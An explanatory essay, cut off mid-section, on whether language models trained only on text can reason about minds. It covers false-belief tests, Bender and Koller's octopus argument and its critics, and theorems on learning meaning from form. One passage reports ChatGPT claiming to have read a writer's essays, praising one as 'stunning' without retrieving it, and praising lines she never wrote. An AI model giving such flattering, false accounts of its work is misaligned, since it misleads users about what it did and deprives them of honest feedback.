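# Why language models trained only on text can appear to reason about minds

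## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Such programs also answer questions about what people believe, want and intend, and many of their answers are right. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how a program could learn to do this from text alone, and about what its success would show. Much of the argument goes back to the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the marks on a page or the bytes in a file, cannot learn what the language means.

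In a short story that illustrates the dispute, David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill it. David comes home and wants to serve it. The story breaks off at "David goes to get the wine from the", and the next word could be "garage" or "fridge". The wine is in the fridge, but David has no way of knowing that, so he should go to the garage. The story belongs to a set that the cognitive scientist Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023, and *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reprints it. People gave the right answer to stories like this one about 83% of the time.

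To prefer "garage", a program that has only predicted text might need to track where the wine was, where it is now, who moved it and who was out of the house, and then work out from David's absence what he will do next. Or it might need much less, because in stories where somebody leaves and an object moves, the person who left usually goes back to the old place. A program could learn that pattern without anything we would call a grasp of David's beliefs.

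### What a model learns from, and what it never gets

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position t in a text, it computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. Training scores each prediction by its loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token was "garage", a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 6.6 bits. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual token slightly more probable. Training repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. The largest model that Rivière and colleagues tested, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, had processed 5 trillion tokens by the end of its main training phase.

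The same arithmetic lets a researcher question a program that can only continue text. The researcher gives the model the wine story up to its last "the", reads the probabilities it assigns to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word, and computes log₂(p(garage)/p(fridge)). A result above zero counts as the answer "garage".

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce another question, since lists of questions are a common kind of text. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant model, the kind people chat with. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) lists three post-training methods used for OLMo 2, whose developers publish both the training data and snapshots of the model taken during training. Supervised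 fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose solutions a program can check, and rewards correct solutions.

Pretraining lacks several features of conversation. The model has no partner, since people wrote the training text for one another and nobody receives the model's guesses. The only objective is to reduce the loss. The model shares no scene with anyone, so when the word "fridge" comes up, there is no fridge to look at or point to. Nobody tells it whether it has been understood, either. If it predicts "fridge" where the author wrote "garage", the only correction is the word "garage", with no indication that the mistake concerned what David had seen. The training text does include many conversations, including quarrels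 over misunderstandings and people rephrasing their questions, but these show how people responded to each other's remarks, and the model gets no such response to its own.

Post-training supplies a little of what was missing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compare it with the pressures that shape human conversation, because it rewards helpful replies and penalises failures to work out what the user wants. These signals also reach the model as text and numbers, so in a sense an assistant model has still learned from text alone. But ratings of which reply served a person better carry information about how hearers respond, and ordinary text prediction includes no such ratings. Claims about what text alone can teach are therefore claims about pretraining, and a test on a finished assistant cannot settle them by itself.

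The training stages overlap somewhat. OLMo 2 goes through a middle phase before post-training, and the data for that phase include FLAN, a collection that researchers built to teach models to follow instructions. So a base model may already have been trained on many questions paired with suitable answers. It learned to predict them like any other text, but someone with a strict definition of "mere text" might exclude them.

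### The false-belief task

Psychologists use the term "mentalizing" for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what those others will do. The older name, "theory of mind", comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees and is still the usual one in AI research. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to clarify the vocabulary by asking a panel of specialists to assess definitions. Ninety percent accepted a broad definition of mentalizing as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The panel wanted to reserve "theory of mind" for the use of everyday psychological knowledge and rules of thumb to attribute mental states, but the two terms remain interchangeable in most writing about language models. The phrase "mentalizing-like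 behaviour" is useful for output that fits what someone believes or wants, whatever process produced it. Choosing "garage" is mentalizing-like behaviour, whether or not it is also mentalizing.

The standard test of reasoning about minds dates from 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The children had to say where Maxi would look when he returned. Because Maxi's belief is false, a correct prediction suggests that the child takes the belief, and not the chocolate's actual location, to be the cause of his action. If the belief were true, a child could answer correctly by saying where the chocolate is, without thinking about Maxi's mind. Bloom and German (2000), who wanted psychologists to stop using the task as a test of theory of mind, pointed out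 that it also requires the child to follow two characters through a story, understand that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now.

Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two such sketches. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds, according to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's online catalogue entry *Theory of Mind*. When 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases, so forgetting does not explain most of their failures.

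Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) later pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. They found that children were wrong more than 80% of the time at 30 months, right half the time at about 44 months, and reliably above chance from 48 months. A child who was guessing between two places would be right about half the time. Very young children do much worse because they consistently predict that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

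A child or program that always named the object's original location would get every false-belief item right without tracking anyone's beliefs. Researchers therefore add a true-belief control, which is the same story except that the character sees the move. In the control version of the wine story, David watches Marta carry the bottles to the fridge before he goes out for snacks. He still leaves and comes back, but "fridge" is now the correct answer. Trott and colleagues also varied whether the last sentence names a belief (an explicit cue) or only an action (an implicit cue).

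| What David saw | Last words of the passage | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| He was out when Marta moved the wine (false belief) | "David goes to get the wine from the" (implicit cue) | garage |
| He was out when Marta moved the wine (false belief) | "David thinks the wine is in the" (explicit cue) | garage |
| He watched Marta move the wine (true belief) | "David goes to get the wine from the" (implicit cue) | fridge |
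| He watched Marta move the wine (true belief) | "David thinks the wine is in the" (explicit cue) | fridge |

The full set has 192 passages, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, because the order in which the two places come up is also switched. A program that always picked the place mentioned last would score 50%, as would one that always picked the original location. The wording of the question matters a lot for language models but hardly at all for children. Wellman and colleagues found no reliable difference in children's answers between asking where Maxi will look and asking where he thinks the chocolate is.

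Psychologists devised the control for children under four, to check that those who failed the false-belief version could follow the plot, and mostly they could. Several laboratories later gave it to older children. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, describe the result as a U-shaped curve. Around the age at which children start to pass the false-belief task, they start to fail the control. They say the character will go to the object's old place, even though the character saw it being moved, and they start passing the control again only at about eight to ten.

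One explanation is that these children are not reasoning about beliefs. They may be using a cruder rule: people who see something know about it and act correctly, and people who don't see it act incorrectly. There are only two cupboards, so the rule gives the right answer whenever the character missed the move. It gives the wrong answer in the control, where the character comes back into the room and cannot at that moment see inside the cupboard. Another explanation is that the control question is so trivial that children who have begun to wonder why people ask things suspect a trick. Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven with control stories altered to make the question less odd. The children passed both kinds of story, even in conditions where the cruder rule predicts failure. Rakoczy had argued for the suspicious-question account before, but the experiment tested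 the two accounts against each other fairly directly, and the results counted against the cruder rule. The rule is still a reason for caution about false-belief tests, since following it can produce a perfect score without any reasoning about beliefs.

### Character, author, user

"Reasoning about minds" can mean reasoning about at least three different people. Suppose somebody pastes the wine story into an assistant and adds, "Can you make the ending less obvious?" The character, David, believes that the wine is in the garage. The author was a researcher building a test, which is why the story keeps repeating the names of the two places. The user wants a rewrite and may not care where David goes, so a reply could get David's belief right and still be useless to them.

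False-belief tests are about the character, which makes them a rather special case. David has no life outside the passage, so the words on the page, along with some ordinary knowledge of how people behave, settle what he saw and what he believes. Authors and users wanted something before they wrote anything, and their words are only evidence of what it was. Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve in a hearer by saying something, so they are concerned with authors and users. During pretraining there is no user. The training text has many authors, but nobody addresses the model until somebody runs it.

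*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act as well as answer, draws a related distinction between predicting what another agent thinks or will do and adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. It describes adapting as neglected. The wine story requires only prediction, but an assistant talking to a confused customer must also adapt its behaviour.

### Behaviour and understanding

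People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether training on text alone produces the behaviour, meaning that a base model chooses "garage" when David was out and "fridge" when he was watching, and still does so when the wording changes. An experiment can answer this. The second is whether a model that behaves this way understands anything about David, and the answer depends partly on what one counts as understanding.

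For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means recovering the communicative intent behind it, and a perfect score on stories about David would not show whether a model does that. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, instead distinguish matching people's behaviour from matching the computation that produces it, and they object that tests have concentrated on behaviour. They object partly on practical grounds, because mentalizing shows itself in endlessly many ways and a field that only compares answers will never finish adding tests. By their standard, what matters is whether a model reaches "garage" by representing what David saw or by a shortcut like the rule about seeing that children supposedly use. This is an empirical question, though a hard one to answer.

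The psychologist Michal Kosinski set off much of the recent debate by giving such tests to language models. He posed a dilemma, which *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) restates. Either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and psychologists must rethink the tests and perhaps drop them. But a test can work for children and mislead about models, because what a right answer shows depends on how else the test-taker could have reached it. A model could have drawn on thousands of stories in its training text about things that move while someone's back is turned, which a four-year-old has not read.

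Even in people, a test score is disputable evidence of ability. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite evidence that false-belief scores are stable on retesting and correlate with everyday skills such as detecting lies. Rivière and colleagues cite other studies in which the scores correlated poorly with related measures.

The two questions overlap at one point. Bender and Koller's thesis is about understanding, but they also make a prediction about behaviour, that a system that has learned only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. An experiment could check that prediction. The wine story may not be sensitive enough, since the text already contains all the information about David that the test requires.

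## Bender and Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller were responding to claims, in research papers and newspapers, that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understood" language. Those models date from 2018 and 2019 and were weak by current standards, but Bender and Koller meant their argument to cover any system, of any size, that learns only by predicting strings. The argument depends heavily on how they define "meaning".

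### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation M ⊆ E × I between the expressions E of a language and the communicative intents I that people have. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression e to an intent i that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding is the process of retrieving i from e.

Conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across uses, comes in between. Each language has a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, made up of pairs (e, s) that link an expression e to its conventional meaning s. Linguists have many competing theories of what conventional meanings look like, and Bender and Koller do not choose among them. They assume only that a conventional meaning has an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true of the world.

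Suppose Marta has burnt the party snacks and shouts "Open the window!" to David. The expression e is those three words. C pairs them with a conventional meaning s, roughly a request that the hearer cause a certain window to be open, which would be the same in a car or an office. The intent i is that David should let the smoke out of the kitchen now by opening the window next to him. M pairs e with this intent, but also with the intent of a carsick passenger who wants air and that of a colleague on the phone who wants a program brought up on a screen. David gets s from his knowledge of English. To infer i from s, he also needs to notice the smoke and have some idea of what Marta wants.

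So David could not work out the intent behind these words on this occasion from a complete list of the pairs in M alone. Bender and Koller accept this, and say that listeners rely on hypotheses about the speaker's state of mind. One of their examples is a photographer who asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", meaning a pose with one hand inside the coat. On this account, mentalizing is part of understanding by definition, so a system that could not mentalize could not understand a request to open a window.

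Intents are always about something outside language, but that thing need not be physical. Bender and Koller's examples include bank accounts, computer file systems and worlds that exist only in the speaker's mind.

### The octopus

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

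At first A makes small talk, and O may well pass for B. Small talk is mainly social, and replies only have to fit what came before. Bender and Koller use this stage to show that fluent conversation is weak evidence of understanding.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it, and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it has noticed that B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. The reply may satisfy A, but Bender and Koller argue that this would be because A alone gives it meaning.

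Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs O for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller intend this stage to show that imitation fails in a new situation that requires connecting words to things. They say O would fail the test here, except that the bear eats A before she can notice. They also typed a version of A's message into a public GPT-2 demo, which returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

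The bear stage is less decisive than it looks, because A is asking only for words. Somebody who had read a great deal about bears and sticks, but had never seen either, might send back something useful. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) make this point in *The Singleton Fallacy* by giving the octopus more to read. They agree that an octopus limited to the messages of two islanders could not cope with anything new. But they argue that if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years, it might describe a bear accurately and give a reasonably creative answer about the sticks, even though it still could not recognise a bear. Bender and Koller had anticipated an appeal to quantity. They say that O can listen for as long as it likes and still not learn meaning, because what it lacks is different in kind from text.

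### Java without a computer, English beside photographs

Advising A also takes reasoning and invention, as Bender and Koller acknowledge, so they add two narrower cases.

In one of their thought experiments, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They then ask it to execute a program. The meaning of a Java program is easy to state because the program is in effect a function from inputs to outputs. Programming languages are also designed to be unambiguous, so what a program conventionally means is nearly always what its programmer meant. The example therefore isolates the question of whether a model can learn what code does from its form alone, without having to guess what anyone had in mind.

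In the other test, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then receives a photograph and the question "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and patently unfair, because the training data don't include how programs run or what English words refer to.

That diagnosis can be challenged, at least for the photographs. Models represent words and images as long lists of numbers, and the pattern of distances among the words partly resembles the pattern among the images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses this resemblance to argue that an octopus with visual experience could try many ways of laying one pattern over the other until they matched. If that works without labelled pairs, the octopus could recover the missing connection. Bender and Koller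 could not object that the pictures had supplied the grounding, because their own example includes the pictures.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its illustrations, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To understand an expression is to retrieve the communicative intent behind it, which hearers do by way of its conventional meaning.
2. Communicative intents concern things outside language, and conventional meanings need interpretations that connect them to such things.
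3. A system can learn a relation only if its training data carry enough information about what stands on each side and which items go together.
4. The training data of a language model consist of form alone.
5. Form alone does not carry enough information about intents or interpretations.
6. So a language model learns neither M nor C, and does not understand the language it processes.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which can be read in two ways. The weaker reading, that text does not contain windows, smoke or wishes, is plainly true. The conclusion requires the stronger reading, that no learner could infer enough about intents from the traces those intents leave in text. This is harder to establish, because learners often infer things that their data do not contain.

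Bender and Koller describe the messages between A and B as a projection of the islanders' intents into linguistic forms, and they think it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) also describe text as a projection, in their case of how people use concepts in thought, but they are much more hopeful. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. Mathematicians have shown that a single series of measurements can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with many dimensions. Sahlgren and Carlsson add that if intents affect which words people choose, a model can learn those effects from the words.

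These comparisons show that we can't tell whether text carries enough information about what people want just from the fact that it contains less than a mind does. They don't show that text does carry enough, and Piantadosi and Hill themselves claim only that some properties of meaning could plausibly be inferred from it. Settling the question requires either mathematics or experiments. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, from 2026, uses mathematics and, like Bender and Koller, focuses on the speaker's intent.

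### What the argument implies about answers to questions about minds

Bender and Koller defend three claims, and one can be true while another is false. They hold that text lacks the signal needed to learn meaning, that a system trained only on text will therefore fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and that when such a system's output seems to make sense, the human reader has supplied the meaning.

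If text lacks the signal needed to learn meaning, a base model that answers "garage" in the wine story has not learned what a garage is or what the story's writer intended. It may still answer correctly every time, because the passage supplies what the test requires. A perfect score would therefore be consistent with this claim taken alone.

Bender and Koller make a bolder claim when they predict that O must fail somewhere. They reason that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They assume that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. But a pocket calculator can do far more sums than anyone could list by following a procedure, without storing the answers or knowing what anyone is counting. A text-trained model might likewise have learned procedures for working out what a character will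 do. Bender and Koller's prediction therefore also requires that no procedure learned from text could be general enough.

To look for such a failure in mentalizing, one would test the model on a person who wants something unusual and leaves part of it unsaid. But Bender and Koller do not specify how sensitive a test has to be. Without a limit set in advance, a defender of their argument could always dismiss a test the model passed as too easy.

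The claim about readers has a long history. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions, and users formed attachments to it. Bender and Koller note that people do this even when they know the partner is artificial. A reads O's messages as English and fills in their meaning from what she believes about B.

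*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a recent case. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. It assured her that it would read them as an editor would, and called the first one "stunning" without having retrieved the text. Later it praised lines she had never written. Anyone who took the praise at face value would have credited the program with taste, close attention and an interest in her career, none of which played any part in producing the praise.

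Readers may supply some of the meaning themselves, which is a serious worry in open conversation. When an assistant writes that a user sounds more hurt than angry, much of the apparent insight may come from the user's own mentalizing. This doesn't explain scores on the wine stories well, because those scores are calculated directly from the model's probabilities and don't depend on how a reader interprets its answers.

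Philosophers disagree about how much meaning a model's sentences have apart from what the reader contributes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that they have no literal meaning, because literal meaning depends on intentions. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention decides whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment. Even which language's conventions apply depends on an intention. Stone and Stojnić reply that meaning requires much less. They hold that ChatGPT's sentences had their ordinary English meanings, which is why one can say that they were false. Bender and Koller seem closer to Stone and Stojnić on this point than one might expect, since they say that A recovers the conventional meaning that English associates with O's words, but deny that O had any intent in sending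 them.

### What Bender and Koller concede

Published Java code includes unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a given input and check the output. A test might state that add(2, 3) should equal 5. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that these tests put inputs and outputs into the text. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them, but added that a human developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

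It is not obvious why a developer has to step in, since a model that predicts the text of unit tests lowers its loss by getting the 5 right, whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is. The concession is also hard to limit to code. When a novelist writes that Marta told David to open the window because the kitchen was full of smoke, the sentence contains both an expression and the intent behind it.

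Bender and Koller could answer that "full of smoke" is just more form. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that someone who speaks no Chinese could not learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition is also in Chinese. Smoke also cannot appear in a text, whereas the numeral that an addition program outputs can. Answers about minds fall somewhere in between, because a text cannot contain David's belief but can contain a report of where he went to look. Thousands of such reports might teach a model a good deal about how people who missed something behave.

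Bender and Koller also concede that a sufficiently sophisticated model might learn some aspects of meaning from labeled training data, which they say goes beyond form. Examples include reading-comprehension collections, which pair passages with questions and answers, and collections that mark whether one sentence follows from another. Bender and Koller also describe conversations annotated with signs of success or failure as a promising source of grounding. By that standard, their argument does not apply to assistant models, and it may not apply to every base model either, since OLMo 2's middle phase of training includes questions and answers.

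In 2018 researchers trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to link them. Bender and Koller concede that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. That position is consistent, but it shows how a task can stop counting as a test of meaning once a system trained on form can do it, which weakens the prediction that such systems will fail.

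### Does the definition settle the matter?

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the core argument that if meaning is a relation between language and a reality outside language, a system exposed only to language has no access to meaning. But Bowman thinks that people have drawn too much from this argument, which implies nothing about how well such a system performs on tasks that consist entirely of language. Bowman imagines a translation system that has built a rich internal model of the world from text and interprets each sentence by consulting it. Under the definition, this system would still work without meaning. Bowman also found papers that cited Bender and Koller as though they had measured the performance of particular models.

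Bender and Koller defend their definition of meaning by saying that they made it as general as they could, and that a definition with no link to anything outside language would ignore a core function of language, which is to convey intents. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it does not answer Bowman's point about performance, and the prediction that text-trained systems will fail still needs separate evidence.

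Some of the disagreement among researchers may also come from differing definitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural-language researchers who responded agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey predates most current models, and respondents could have interpreted "non-trivial" in different ways.

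### Reference, and the relations between concepts

Other replies grant that text may not reveal what words refer to, but deny that reference is all there is to meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson describe someone who carries a heavy load to a door and calls out "door!" A bystander might be able to use the word correctly in sentences, point to the right object, or see that the person needs help. These are different kinds of understanding, and the "singleton fallacy" in their title is the assumption that there is only one. In their view, language models acquire a structural understanding of how expressions relate to each other, while Bender and Koller's definition mainly concerns recognizing what the speaker wants.

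They also argue that this definition has an absurd consequence. A scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables can sort its partner's replies into a few categories of intent. If understanding means retrieving intents, the chatbot understands more than a language model that does nearly as well as people on reading comprehension. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot retrieves only the few intents its programmers listed in advance, so it covers a tiny part of M.

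Piantadosi and Hill defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. Stamps could be made of glass or be too small to see, and nobody has considered every possible kind, so knowing the word cannot mean knowing a list of the things it refers to. Text contains a great deal about paying, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also cite research in which models trained on text recovered much of the geometry of human colour judgements.

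Piantadosi and Hill's reply partly misreads Bender and Koller's argument, presenting it as the claim that reference determines meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of intents, which can be about abstract or imaginary things, so words like "justice", which refer to nothing visible, are not counterexamples. Piantadosi and Hill address intentions separately, and think models probably plan implicitly when they produce language, though in a less sophisticated way than people do. Elsewhere they list knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words among the things models still lack, which is close to what Bender and Koller say is missing.

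But conceptual roles may matter more for words about the mind than for words like "coconut", because nobody can point to a belief. A child who learns "thinks" has to connect it with seeing, being told, forgetting and looking in the wrong place, and people often write about those connections. If meaning includes conceptual role, a text-trained model could learn part of the meaning of "David thinks the wine is in the garage" without learning what wine is like. Bender and Koller would presumably call this a useful reflection of meaning, as they did when they granted that BERT had probably learned something about meaning.

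### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that they may. Imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credited him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about the man fits Gödel better. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. According to a philosophical tradition called externalism, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

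The text a model learns from has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words might refer in the way Luke's do if the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, but they do not claim to have shown that it does. A speaker may also need at least an implicit intention to use a word as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

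Bender and Koller can accept nearly all of this. Mandelkern and Linzen point out in a footnote that the 2020 argument is about whether a system can *learn* the relation between words and things, while theirs is about whether its words *stand* in that relation. O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though O could not pick one out of a pile. Borrowed reference changes little for answers about other minds. It could make a model's sentence about David's belief meaningful, and true or false, but it would not explain how the model arrived at it.

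Their closing example further challenges the octopus argument. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to other people only by a text screen, and he gradually learns to converse through it. Most people would say that he has joined the community of speakers and that his words refer. If so, isolation from the physical world cannot be what prevents O from learning meaning. But Izzy writes to people who answer him, while O learned by eavesdropping, so Bender and Koller could say that interaction makes the difference. Readers may also attribute intentions to Izzy because he is human.

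### What Bender and Koller say now

Neither Bender nor Koller has withdrawn the argument. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) restated the octopus case and again concluded that a learner with access only to form learns patterns in form. The lecture emphasized what readers do more than the 2020 paper did. Knowing a language takes a reader from a text to its conventional meaning, which Bender called only the first step. In one of Bender's examples, a person wonders aloud about taking an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. The other person says yes, then denies having recommended the umbrella. The first person had inferred the recommendation. Readers of a book cannot check such inferences with its author, but according to Bender they still "project a model of mind".

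In *LLMs for language and reasoning*, the abstract of a talk for the summer term, Koller (2026) praised the text and code that models produce, and promised arguments that their training cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding. This claim is weaker than the one from 2020, that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, because it rules out only human-level understanding. It is also broader, because Koller's example is ChatGPT, an assistant model that has learned from people's judgements as well as from text. Many of the most capable models now train on images too. Since these models are not trained on form alone, an argument against them has to show that the added data are also insufficient.

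## Mathematical results on what text can reveal about meaning

Bender and Koller argued that text carries too little information about what people mean, but they did not prove it. Computer scientists have since proved some theorems that seem to support this argument and others that seem to contradict it. The theorems use different assumptions about how people produce text and different standards for what a learner must recover, so their relevance to language models depends on how well these match real writing and reading.

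### Learning from statements of equality

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests that Bender and Koller had conceded might teach a learner what code means. A line such as "assert x == 3" indicates that two expressions have the same value, provided that programmers mostly write tests that pass. English sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" work similarly.

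Merrill and colleagues gave an imaginary learner unlimited access to such statements to find out how much it could learn from them. In each assertion query, the learner picks two expressions and some surrounding text, and an oracle that is always right tells it whether the two have the same value there, but not what that value is.

The learner's task is to emulate the language. It first turns each expression into a representation, and can query the oracle any number of times as long as it eventually stops. A second program, with no access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context, and must always decide correctly whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The same two programs must work for every language in a given class, because the learner is not told in advance which language it has been given.

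Emulation is possible for every strongly transparent language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since 2+6 is worth 8 in any longer sum. The proof is a recipe:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. To represent an expression, go down the list and ask the oracle about each string in turn.
3. Stop at the first string that has the same value as the expression, and use its position in the list as the representation.
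4. To compare two expressions, check whether their positions are the same.

The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. For both 2+6 and 4+4 the first match is the string "8", so they get the same number, while expressions with different values get different numbers. The learner has only compared the expressions on their own, but in a transparent language the result holds in every context.

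This learner can identify which expressions are equal, but nothing connects its representations to quantities of actual things. Bender and Koller would not call that meaning. Merrill and colleagues agree that a system with no access to the world cannot learn what words refer to, but they were testing the further claim that it could not even behave as if it understood.

### A number that no finite set of questions reveals

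Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation can be impossible for languages in which values depend on context. They built a family of tiny languages based on Python. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is less than M. The program then prints either leq() or True. The value of n is written in the program and varies from one program to another. M is the same for every program in a language, but it is not written in any of them, and in one of the languages it is infinite.

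The learner has to work out when leq() has the same value as True. Suppose M is infinite, so the oracle always answers "same". The learner must stop asking at some point. If the largest n it has tried by then is 1,000, it would have received the same answers in the language where M is 1,001, and would have built the same representations. But when n is 1,001, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second, so whatever the second program answers will be wrong for one of them. The same problem arises however large a number the learner tries.

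The impossibility in this proof comes from requiring perfect answers in infinitely many contexts after a finite number of questions. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a limit of one million. Without a limit, a learner that could run the programs would have the same difficulty, because it too would have seen leq() print True for every value up to some n and would have to guess about the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning from text is worse than learning from experience.

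Merrill and colleagues wrote that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expected natural language to be harder. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in natural language "the dog" refers to different dogs in different situations. Natural language also has many authors who disagree. If the oracle returns yes whenever at least one author would accept an equality, even unlimited queries may not be enough to determine whether two expressions are equivalent.

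Other differences could make natural language easier. Emulation allows no errors, but people make many and still understand each other well enough. Text may also contain useful clues beyond the statements of equality that the oracle provides.

### Sentences about belief

English is not strongly transparent, partly because of how people talk about beliefs. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) proves this with the example of Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is a hero. In a strongly transparent language, a name would contribute the same value everywhere, so swapping two names for the same man could never make a true sentence false.

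The theorem about transparent languages therefore does not cover sentences about what people believe or want, which matter most here. The impossibility theorem does not cover them either, because some non-transparent languages can still be emulated.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much transparency matters to an actual network. They created an artificial language of logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and trained a model with GPT-2's design on about 819 million lines, each stating that two formulas were equal. No line gave a formula's value directly. A small classifier then used the model's internal activity to judge whether two new formulas were equal. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with about 50% when it used an untrained model's activity.

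Next they changed the language so that "not true" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of "true" in another. Accuracy fell to about 80%, so dependence on context made learning harder but did not prevent it. When they left out training lines stating that a formula equals itself, accuracy fell to chance even in the transparent language. Still, the experiment is evidence against Bender and Koller's suggestion that no model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals".

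For English, Wu and colleagues used pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". One can be true and the other false if she doesn't know who Gagarin was. They added a second clause to each sentence so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting verbs like "wants" alone. The classifier, which read the activity of GPT-2 and BERT, then did no better than chance at judging whether the sentences were equivalent. This is weak evidence about what text can teach, because both models are old and small, and Wu and colleagues suspected that people would also call such sentences equivalent unless somebody explained the task.

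### Recovering entailment from writers' habits

People rarely repeat information they have just given their readers. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this habit to prove a more positive result about entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

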